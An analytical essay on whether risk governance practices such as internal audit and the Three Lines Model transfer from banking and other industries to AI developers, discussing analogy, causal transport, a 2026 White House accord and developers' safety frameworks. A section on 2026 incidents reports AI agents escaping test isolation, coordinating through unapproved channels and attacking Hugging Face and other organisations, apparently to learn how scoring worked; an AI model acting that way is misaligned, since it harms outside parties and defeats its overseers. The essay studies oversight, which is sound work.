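| Naming an owner for each known risk | Somewhat harder | The developer has to agree with its customers on who does what |
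| Checking whether staff follow procedures | Little changed | An auditor can sample decisions without studying every use |
| Reporting to the board independently of executives | Unchanged | It depends on who appoints the auditor and who can dismiss her |
| Stopping a release or withdrawing a model | Unchanged as a matter of authority | The decision affects more customers, so the pressure against it may be greater |

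Schuett's doubt is therefore well founded for the upper rows of the table but weak for the lower ones. Directors who can't follow virology and network security depend even more on someone who will tell them when the specialists disagree or have run out of time. An independent auditor can do that without being a virologist, but can't warn them about a danger that none of the specialists has thought of.

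## What can be inferred from one industry to another

AI developers resemble banks in some ways, and drug companies, chemical makers and cloud providers in others. A list of resemblances does not show whether a finding from one of these industries applies to AI developers, because most of the resemblances may be irrelevant to that finding.

Some British court cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrate this. In 1932, judges decided that a drinks maker owed a duty of care to a consumer who fell ill from ginger beer with a dead snail in the bottle. Judges later applied the same principle to a firm whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse, but not to a workman injured by a defective crane. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the principle depended on the consumer having had no chance to examine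 the ginger beer. The workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

### Which likenesses count

An additional similarity can weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might also exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was a better candidate for life then because cold hinders life. Similarly, if audits reduced losses at a bank whose bonuses rewarded risk-taking, they would probably work better at an AI company without such bonuses than at one with them, even though the company with them is more like the bank.

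The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that a good analogy between two cases needs a causal link, in the first case, between the features the two share and the feature someone wants to infer in the second. She also required that the second case not lack anything essential to that link. A bank and an AI company may both have auditors who report to the board, but this similarity supports an inference from the bank to the AI company only if reporting to the board helped reduce the bank's losses.

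The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that both conditions are useful but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and inferred that metal points would attract lightning as they attract electricity. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, yet he was right. A strong correlation, such as the one between powerful risk officers and smaller losses at banks, can therefore be a reasonable starting point. But Franklin treated his analogy only as a reason to do the experiment.

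Whether a difference between industries is essential also depends on the conclusion being drawn. For example, AI's wide range of uses matters for a claim about listing every possible harm, but not for a claim about who should be able to dismiss the auditor.

In 2010, the philosopher Paul Bartha reduced the test for an analogy to two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the result in the source case, and there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could exist in the target case. For internal audit at a bank, the connection might be that an auditor finds a weak control and tells the directors, who make a manager fix it. The analogy is weakest at the first step, because an AI company's auditors may not understand the work well enough to find the weak control.

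John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can identify good analogies. He thinks whether an analogy is good depends on facts about the particular case, which someone has to investigate. The encyclopedia includes the objection that this leaves people without much guidance when the relevant facts are unclear. But his advice is useful to a board because it directs attention to how the company works.

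Even a good analogy usually supports only a modest conclusion. In a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran notes that analogies are much weaker than statistical arguments, and that people typically use them in fields they don't yet understand well. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curve in a way he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed this. The resemblance to morphine was a good reason to run those tests, but doctors would have needed the results before prescribing the drug.

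### What a practice needs from its surroundings

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the term "support factors" for the conditions a cause needs to have its effect. Smaller classes, for example, may help pupils much more if their teachers are good. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, also discusses insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from malaria only if users hang them properly, but which people in some places have used for fishing. Similarly, an AI company's auditors could do their job well and still not reduce risk if its directors used the audit reports mainly to reassure investors.

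Looking for support factors also shows a company which conditions for the effect are missing, and it might be able to create some of them. For example, if research leads can ignore audit findings, the board can require them to reply in writing.

It is hard to know when the list of support factors is complete. Bank managers may take auditors seriously partly because a regulator reads the same reports, and a researcher who studied only banks might never notice this, since every bank has a regulator. According to Szu-Ting Chen (陳思廷, 2015) in *How to Move across the Boundaries?*, the philosopher Daniel Steel has complained that Cartwright's approach is no more than simple induction, which means expecting what happened before to happen again. The complaint seems too harsh when a company checks each factor, but it is fair when someone merely assumes the factors are present.

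### Comparing how the effect comes about

Steel proposes comparing the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the source and in the target. His example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether the human body processes the poison as the animals' bodies do.

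In Steel's method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the source, such as a poison in animals. They then compare the source with the target, here humans, at a late step through which any effect must pass. If the poison causes the same change at that step in humans, earlier differences between humans and animals have not stopped it, so researchers don't need to study every step in humans.

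For internal audit, the late step is that someone at the company acts differently. A manager may repair a fault after an audit, or an engineer may take more care because she expects one. A developer should therefore look first at how its staff respond when someone independent raises a problem. If research leads have dismissed every warning from outside testers, the new auditors' skill at finding faults matters little.

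To justify applying a finding to a target, people have to know something about the target, but they may need to know so much that they no longer need the finding. This problem is called the extrapolator's circle. For example, an AI developer could introduce auditors in a few teams to see whether they work as they do at banks. But the trial would also show whether audits reduce faults at the company, so the developer would no longer need the evidence from banks. Steel's method is meant to avoid the circle by requiring only partial knowledge of the target, though Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss doubts that researchers escaped it in the aflatoxin case.

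Khosrowi thinks Steel's method has more trouble predicting the effect of something new. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin, so researchers could look for its traces. But in a region that has never had bed nets, no statistics can show whether people would hang them up. Similarly, the records of a company without internal auditors can't show how its managers would treat audit findings.

Such a company can still investigate parts of the process. Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people what they would do with a free net. A developer could test candidate auditors on planted faults and ask engineers, anonymously, whether they would tell an auditor about a problem their manager wanted to hide.

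These checks would not show how large the benefit will be, because people are often wrong about what they would do, and managers have a reason to claim that they would welcome criticism. But the checks take little effort, and the evidence from other industries is still useful because it helps the developer decide what to check.

### Adjusting for a different mix of work

If researchers know how well a practice works for each kind of unit in the source, they can calculate its effect in a target with a different mix. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. They take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

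`P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)`

For internal audit, the symbols would have these meanings:

- `x` is the practice, here internal audit, and `do(x)` means that someone introduces it, as opposed to a researcher finding it already in place.
- `y` is the outcome, here a failure that nobody detects.
- `z` is the kind of unit, either routine or research.
- `P` is a probability in the source, `P*` is a probability in the target, and the upright bar means "given".
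- `P(y | do(x), z)` is therefore the chance of an undetected failure in an audited unit of kind `z` in the source.
- `P*(z)` is the share of the target's units that are of kind `z`.
- `Σz` means adding up the results for every kind of unit.

In an invented example, 10 of every 100 units have an undetected failure each year without audits, whether they do routine work or research. Audits cut this by 30 percent in routine units, to 7 in 100, but by only 10 percent in research units, to 9 in 100. In the source industry, 80 percent of units are routine, so the failure rate with audits is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.4 in 100, a reduction of 26 percent. At the AI company, 10 percent of units are routine, so the rate with audits is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.8 in 100, a reduction of 12 percent.

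Anyone who applied the 26 percent directly to the AI company would expect more than twice the real benefit. Audits would still help, so if Schuett's concern about research focus amounts to a difference like this, it affects only the size of the benefit.

The percentages would change if the two kinds of unit started with different failure rates. If 20 of every 100 research units failed without audits, the reductions would be about 23 percent in the source and 11 percent at the AI company.

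The formula also assumes that audits work equally well in the same kind of unit in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this assumption can fail when researchers group people by a proxy for the real cause. If researchers don't know people's ages, they might group them by language skill, which is related to age. But if New Yorkers learn the language at a different age, people with the same skill in the two cities may differ in age, and so respond differently to the treatment.

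The label "research unit" could be misleading in the same way, because the size of the reduction may depend on whether auditors understand the work. A bank's research unit might build models of loan defaults, which its auditors have seen for years, while an AI company's research unit tries a training method that nobody outside the team understands. The 10 percent reduction at the bank would then be too optimistic an estimate for the AI company.

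Khosrowi warns that reweighting corrects only for how common each kind of unit is, not for a practice having a weaker or opposite effect in the target. His example is extra lessons, which may help pupils at one school but harm them at another where classmates mock anyone who attends. Auditors could have the opposite effect at an AI company if researchers stopped writing down their doubts because an auditor would read them.

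*Anchors Away* (2026), a statistics paper on comparing treatments across separate studies, states two further assumptions. The first is that the treatment is the same wherever people use it, apart from differences that the researchers measure or model. This is doubtful for internal audit, because companies arrange it so differently. The second is that treating one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. This may not hold for AI companies, because they compete closely. If an audit delays one company's model, a rival may release a riskier one first, and a study that followed only the audited company would miss this.

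### When the source has nothing similar

The formula cannot be used if the target contains a kind of unit that the source lacks, because it requires the failure rate of audited units of that kind in the source.

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, examined this difficulty with data from a trial of two text messages, one offering home tests for sexually transmitted infections and the other offering tests at a clinic. Among men, 53 percent of those offered a home test took a test within six weeks, compared with 21 percent of those offered a clinic test. Zivich and colleagues left the women out of the data and tried to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57 percent of the patients were women. They had the women's results, so they could check their predictions.

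Zivich and colleagues tried answering the question for men only, which didn't help the clinic decide what to offer women. They also tried ignoring the difference between men and women, which assumes that women respond as men do. They preferred to add outside knowledge about women, with a range for how wrong it might be. This method gave accurate answers, but only with a carefully chosen model of how women respond. Zivich and colleagues point out that simpler methods can look more cautious while making stronger assumptions, because they treat an unknown difference as zero.

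The breadth of AI risk may pose this difficulty. Suppose that 40 percent of the AI company's units work on models whose uses nobody can list, 50 percent do ordinary research, and 10 percent do routine work, and that the source industry has no units of the first kind. All three kinds start with 10 failures in 100, and audits work as before in the ordinary research and routine units.

If audits also cut failures by 30 percent in the new kind of unit, the company's total failures fall by 20 percent. If audits have no effect there, the total falls by only 8 percent. If audits increase failures there by 20 percent, because staff rely on auditors to find dangers the auditors can't detect, the total doesn't change. Researchers can't tell which of these is right from data on banks, however many banks they study.

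The study can still support findings about failures that occur in both industries, such as skipped checks before a launch. A director should therefore ask which units and which kind of failure it covered.

### An average across industries

Researchers could try to avoid these problems by averaging results from many industries. In another invented example, they measure how much a practice raises a safety score in each of several industries and find an average gain of 20 points, with a standard error of 5. The standard error measures how uncertain the average is. The true average is probably between 10 and 30, which is within about two standard errors of 20. This looks like strong evidence that the practice works.

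But *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* explains that a range of this kind shows how precisely researchers know the average, not how much the effect varies between industries. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 15 points, an industry may easily differ from the average by that much or more. To predict the effect in a new industry, researchers have to combine both sources of uncertainty. They square the standard error of the average and the standard deviation, add the squares and take the square root, which gives about 15.8. Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for a 95 percent range, gives 31, so the range for a new industry is about −11 to 51 points.

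On these figures, the practice has about a 1 in 10 chance of making the new industry less safe. Studying many more industries would not narrow the range much. Even if researchers knew the average exactly, the range would still run from about −9 to 49, because industries differ from one another.

With few industries, the range should be even wider, because researchers are unsure how much industries vary. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives a common adjustment. If the average came from ten industries, the adjusted range would run from about −16 to 56. The calculation assumes that the effects follow a bell-shaped curve.

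A more serious problem is that the range covers a new study "conducted in similar conditions", as *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* puts it. If AI companies differ from all the sampled industries more than those industries differ from one another, even the wide range is too narrow.

The best way to narrow the range is to find out why the effects differ. If the practice did well wherever auditors had worked in the industry and badly everywhere else, a developer could compare itself with the first group. Researchers often look for such patterns and still can't explain most of the variation. For the Three Lines Model, they don't have even one sound estimate of the effect on risk.

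### The comparison with nuclear technology

Writers on AI policy often draw lessons from the history of nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The works covered the early years of nuclear technology, rivalry between states, international agreements and domestic safety regulation.

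Only the works on domestic safety deal closely with risk governance in companies. Many of them also draw on aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. Some recommend that developers show in advance that they will keep certain risks below a set limit. Others suggest that private auditors, under public supervision, examine a developer's governance and security, while a public body tests the models for the most serious dangers.

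Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, private companies play a much larger part in AI, people disagree about AI's risks, and AI changes quickly.

Each of these differences matters for only some proposals. Nuclear inspectors can monitor uranium because it is a physical material. Software is difficult to detect, which is a good objection to copying their methods. Some researchers therefore propose controlling advanced computer chips, which are also physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and anyone can copy a model's weights once they are released.

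In reply to the critics, Hatz argues that most uses of the comparison don't depend on close similarity. She finds that researchers use it to borrow concepts, to learn from failures, and to make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. For example, some have adapted mutual assured destruction to suggest that rival states might threaten each other's AI infrastructure to deter attempts at dominance through AI.

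This is a good defence of borrowing concepts and discussing bold proposals, because both only require that an idea be worth considering. It is less convincing as a defence of learning from failures. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some researchers infer that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead would also fail. This inference also depends on transfer between industries, because it assumes that Soviet distrust caused the failure and that similar distrust would decide the outcome for AI. Hatz herself mentions other causes, including excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

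Her selection criteria also limit what her review can show about the value of the comparison. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI, or that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case in enough depth. That makes sense for a review of lessons, but it made her less likely to include works concluding that nuclear history offers no lessons for AI.

Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed also point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular treaty or agency, so its effect is hard to establish even in the original industry. Nobody can calculate from a single case how much the effect varies between technologies, either. Hatz suggests that the most relevant period for comparison may change faster than researchers can study it. Earlier works often looked to the 1940s, while more recent ones look to later treaties and regulation.

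### Questions to ask about a claim of transfer

Suppose a consultant tells the directors of an AI developer that internal audit reduced fraud by 30 percent at banks and will do the same for thefts of the developer's model weights. The directors could ask her the following questions.

1. How do you know that the audits caused the reduction? The banks may have replaced their managers in the same year.
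2. How did the audits reduce fraud? If auditors found employees who could approve their own payments, they might also find researchers who can copy model weights without anyone's permission.
3. What did the auditors need in order to succeed, and who has checked that we have it? Bank auditors may have had a regulator behind them.
4. Would our auditors do the same work as the ones in the study, with the same access?
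5. Which of our teams have no counterpart at a bank, and what are you assuming about them?
6. How much did the results vary from bank to bank, and have you any results from outside banking?
7. What could we observe within six months that would show you were wrong?

If she has good answers to the first four questions, the directors can reasonably expect some benefit. She would also need good answers to the fifth and sixth to defend the 30 percent figure.

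## What the record of AI companies shows

By the end of 2026, AI companies had a record that could be compared with those of banks and drug makers. Many had published safety policies, several had disclosed serious incidents, and six had promised the US government they would adopt something close to the Three Lines Model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. Each company agreed to set up four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full.

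| What the accord calls for | Nearest part of the Three Lines Model | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems | First line | Who owns each risk |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Partly the second line, partly internal audit | Whether the team is independent of management |
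| An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | External assurance | Who qualifies, and what independence requires |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors | Governing body | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

National Law Review points out that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already combine management controls, internal testing, independent testing and board oversight. The accord is therefore good evidence that competing developers think they can copy this arrangement. But the executives signed it after a summer of incidents, when some legislators wanted binding rules, so it is poor evidence that the arrangement will reduce risk.

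The internal team is the weakest match with the Three Lines Model. The accord uses the word "independent" for the outside auditor and the board committee, but not for this team. Internal audit in the technical sense has to be independent of management, but a company could satisfy the accord with a team whose leader reports to a head of research who sets her pay and can dismiss her.

The accord says the board committee receives reports from "the internal and external auditors", which suggests a stronger role for the internal team, as auditors who report to the board. But reporting to the board may not be enough. The Boeing employees who represented the aviation regulator could also report to someone outside management, and many still felt pressure from their managers.

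The internal team also has to both check controls and make sure that the company fixes problems, two jobs that the Three Lines Model keeps apart. Suppose the team finds that an alarm misses one in five attempts by AI agents to reach a forbidden system. The team's engineers may redesign the alarm themselves. If they do, the team will be judging its own design when the board committee asks three months later whether the alarm works. A developer could avoid this by splitting the team, so that some members help engineers repair controls and others only check them and report to the board committee. The accord allows this but doesn't require it.

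The outside audit could also be less rigorous than it sounds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that two developers could both keep the commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter rules about who can carry them out, but Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron support her point. The companies also don't have to publish the auditors' reports, so the public may have to take the companies' word for the results.

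### Deadlines and laws

Officials met the six companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Reuters quotes the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

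Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards, so an auditor who started at once might have no agreed standard to test the controls against. This would do little harm if she spent January helping to decide what the audit should cover, but she shouldn't write the standards she will later use to judge the company.

All these deadlines concern whether a company has a team, an auditor, a committee and some rules. They will make adoption easy to check, but adoption is weak evidence of quality, as the spread of chief risk officers among American banks showed.

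The accord has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which makes safety audits a legal duty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a wave of state laws that also cover safety plans and critical incident reporting. California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, which may answer part of Desai's complaint. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would set requirements for internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation.

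A legal requirement for outside audits strengthens the auditor's position. Under the accord, a developer that dislikes an auditor's findings can end the contract and lose only some goodwill. If the law required an audit, the developer would have to find another auditor, who would probably ask why the previous contract ended.

But a law that holds companies to their own promises can give them a reason to promise less. California's SB 53, an earlier law, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine per violation also equals only about sixteen minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

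The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to the Three Lines Model than the accord does. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most serious risks, a signatory has to decide who oversees its risk management, who owns the risks, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives assurance to the board or another independent body. These duties correspond to the governing body and the three lines. However, the code mentions internal audit only as one of the bodies a company may have, so a developer can sign without creating an internal audit function.

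### What the developers had in place

The six companies already had safety frameworks. All of them, or in Google's case its subsidiary Google DeepMind, were among the twelve developers whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A framework got 0 for not mentioning a practice, 50 for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100 for the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "may" do something scored lower than a promise that it will.

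Each company's grade was the average of four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three, and two more reviewed all the scores. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18. A company that matched the highest score among the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 54.

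The scores for governance show how far each company was from the accord's requirements before it signed:

| Company | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
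| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |

Developers had written much more about how they make decisions about models than about internal audit. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and the highest score was 50 percent, for Microsoft, whose general internal audit covered its framework.

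OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand information from executives and reverse their decisions. Below the board, a Safety Advisory Group reviews what each model can do and what risks remain with safeguards in place, then makes recommendations. Executives can also make decisions without the group. Formally, the board committee already had much of the authority that the accord calls for. But because the framework provided for no internal auditor, the committee had to rely largely on reports from the people it oversaw.

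Anthropic's structure has a different weakness. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models and makes sure the company carries out its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first line or the second. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A chief science officer understands the models well but is also the kind of executive a second line is meant to challenge. Under the version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, another co-founder, made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough.

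Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a counterweight to its founders, so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors. Anthropic also sent the trust its reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and told it of decisions to release a model before carrying them out. No other developer had a clear equivalent. Employees could anonymously report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to the board. These are real checks on the founders, but the trustees, like the directors, relied mainly on the company's own reports.

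Companies can also change these commitments whenever they like. In version 3 of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, and explained its reasons at length. Google DeepMind once named three internal councils that would review its risks, then replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". This change makes it harder for outsiders to ask whether the responsible body met before a release.

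These scores cannot show whether practices from other industries work at AI companies, because Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from those industries. For example, they gave companies credit for having a risk officer because banks and other high-risk businesses have one, and the scores would be the same even if risk officers were useless at AI developers. The researchers call their benchmark "aspirational" and treat the link between better frameworks and lower risk as an assumption.

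The scores also depend on what the researchers assessed. They looked only at the companies' frameworks, and gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, which assessed a wider range of safety practices, also gave Google DeepMind 20 percent but gave Meta only 5 percent. Scoring documents can also give a company too much credit. xAI, for instance, had promised to share the results of its evaluations, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The researchers disclosed one possible conflict of interest. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

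### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has started to show what the accord's outside auditor might look like. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said this work would support its commitments under the accord.

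Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, has a role that an auditor would normally avoid. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug models during training. If Goodfire later had to judge whether the debugging had worked, it would be assessing its own work. Their help may well make the models safer, but it is closer to second-line work than to an audit. Their main audience is OpenAI's staff, although they will also publish their findings.

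In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes the terms on which Apollo can publish its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. These terms improve on the twelve published frameworks, which all scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report without interference or suppression.

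The terms are stricter for what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An engineer afraid of her manager might have no documents to support her account, so the public might never hear it. For risk governance, it matters more whether her account can reach the board committee, as it could through an internal auditor.

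Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but says the pilot falls short of this promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

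Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results reveal much about a model outside the test settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Better access for assessors would not solve this problem, which is the sceptic's objection to auditing without a standard. The objection applies less to an audit of who may stop an experiment or what directors are told, but OpenAI's four assessments concentrate on models, tests and monitoring.

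### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack when AI agents running on them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

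According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. It disclosed another case in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four cases at Anthropic alongside testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a company culture that put growth and speed before safety, and said that this was only one of 80 known incidents, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. These are allegations that OpenAI can contest in court. Together with the companies' and METR's own accounts, they point to several causes, most of them familiar from other industries:

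| Stated cause | Who states it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured tests | Anthropic, about its own incidents | Familiar |
| A flawed test environment without proper oversight | California, about OpenAI | Familiar, if true |
| Growth and speed put before safety | California, about OpenAI | Familiar, if true |
| Late discovery or disclosure | The companies' own dates, and press reports | Familiar |
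| Agents working together through unapproved channels | OpenAI and METR | Specific to AI |
| Dangerous actions that no human directed | OpenAI | Specific to AI |

Misconfiguration is the easiest of these causes for an ordinary auditor to deal with. Before a dangerous test, she can check whether the test environment is as isolated as the approved plan requires, without having to predict what the model will do in it.

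Other industries also have remedies for late notification. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed some of its incidents about three months after they happened. CNA reports that AI firms often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. An AI company could accept a deadline like the seven days that drug companies have for reporting unexpected deaths. But the seven days would start only when the company noticed the incident, so it would also need someone whose job is to look for incidents. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency.

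It is harder to establish whether anyone's duties were unclear. California's claim that OpenAI lacked proper oversight could mean that nobody was watching the test, that someone was watching but had no authority to stop it, or that someone with authority chose to let it run. A company can address the first problem by naming an owner for each test, the second by giving the people who monitor it the power to stop it, and the third by having the board ask why nobody used that power.

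The AI-specific causes would trouble an auditor more. When a rogue trader hides his positions, control staff can question him and look for inconsistencies in his answers. The accounts of the July attack describe no employee who planned it, so interviews with staff would not have revealed a plan. The agents' messages were better evidence, but there were too many for a person to read in time. Someone who read one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than three weeks to finish 70,000. Companies therefore need software that can detect and stop coordination, and auditors who can tell whether that software works.

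OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", while Bonta called it the "predictable result" of the company's culture. His office said it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Their disagreement resembles the wider dispute about whether AI companies are too different from other industries to learn from them. Each side also has an interest in its own account, because OpenAI is less to blame and Bonta's case is weaker if nobody could have foreseen the attack.

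Both descriptions can be partly right. It was new for hundreds of AI agents to join an attack, but isolating a dangerous test and watching it closely are old precautions. OpenAI responded largely with such precautions, promising more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and more resources for intervening quickly when a model misbehaves. The incidents therefore moderately support the view that practices from other industries are useful at AI companies, even against dangers those industries have not faced.

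### Why the record does not show an effect

Nobody can tell from this record whether internal audit or a stronger board committee would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores for their safety frameworks, and both had serious incidents within months. But they build some of the most capable models and run many agents, so they had more opportunities for such incidents. They may also have looked harder for problems and disclosed more of them. For these reasons, their incidents are not evidence against good governance.

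A developer with a low score and no known incidents would be an equally misleading example, because it might have weak models, good luck or poor monitoring. Researchers cannot isolate the effect of one practice because the companies are few (six signed the accord and twelve had their frameworks graded) and differ in many other ways.

Even the incident counts are not comparable. Bonta's figure of 80 for OpenAI comes from an opponent in court, whereas Anthropic reported its four cases itself, and all four involved unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The twentyfold difference between the counts is therefore not evidence that OpenAI is more dangerous.

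Public incident counts can also make a successful practice look like a failure. Suppose a developer has 40 incidents in a year, notices half of them and reports all 20 that it notices. The next year it hires auditors, who reduce the number of incidents to 30 but also help the company notice 80 percent of them, so it reports 24. Reported incidents have risen by a fifth, although the real number has fallen by a quarter.

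Companies are also changing many things at once. Since July, OpenAI has strengthened its controls, published its disclosure framework, brought in outside assessors and signed the accord, and it now has to defend itself in court. If it has fewer incidents in 2027, any of these could be the reason.

### A study the accord might permit

The accord could provide better evidence if companies introduced its audits at different times. Researchers could then compare the research groups or companies that already had audits with those still waiting for them. This is harder because all six companies have to form their audit teams by 3 December. But audits could still reach different parts of a company at different times, since a new team of ten people might need a year to visit every research group in a large company.

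A company could draw lots to decide which groups its auditors visit first. Every group would still get an audit. Researchers would count frequent events, such as tests that begin without approval, agents with access they shouldn't have, and incidents that staff report late. They would have to choose these events before seeing any results.

Suppose auditors visit some groups in January, and the rate of unapproved connections to outside systems in those groups falls from 12 per 1,000 tests in the autumn to 6 in the spring. In groups still waiting for an audit, the rate falls from 10 to 8. Something else, perhaps a new security tool, probably explains the fall of 2 in the waiting groups, and would have helped the audited groups too. The estimated effect of the audits is therefore a fall of 4, not 6. The result becomes more convincing if the rate in the waiting groups also drops sharply when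 auditors visit them in the summer.

Researchers could correct for better detection by planting harmless faults in each group's procedures and recording what share the staff find. In the earlier example, a company that reported 24 incidents and found 80 percent of planted faults would have an estimated true total of 24 ÷ 0.8, or 30. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones.

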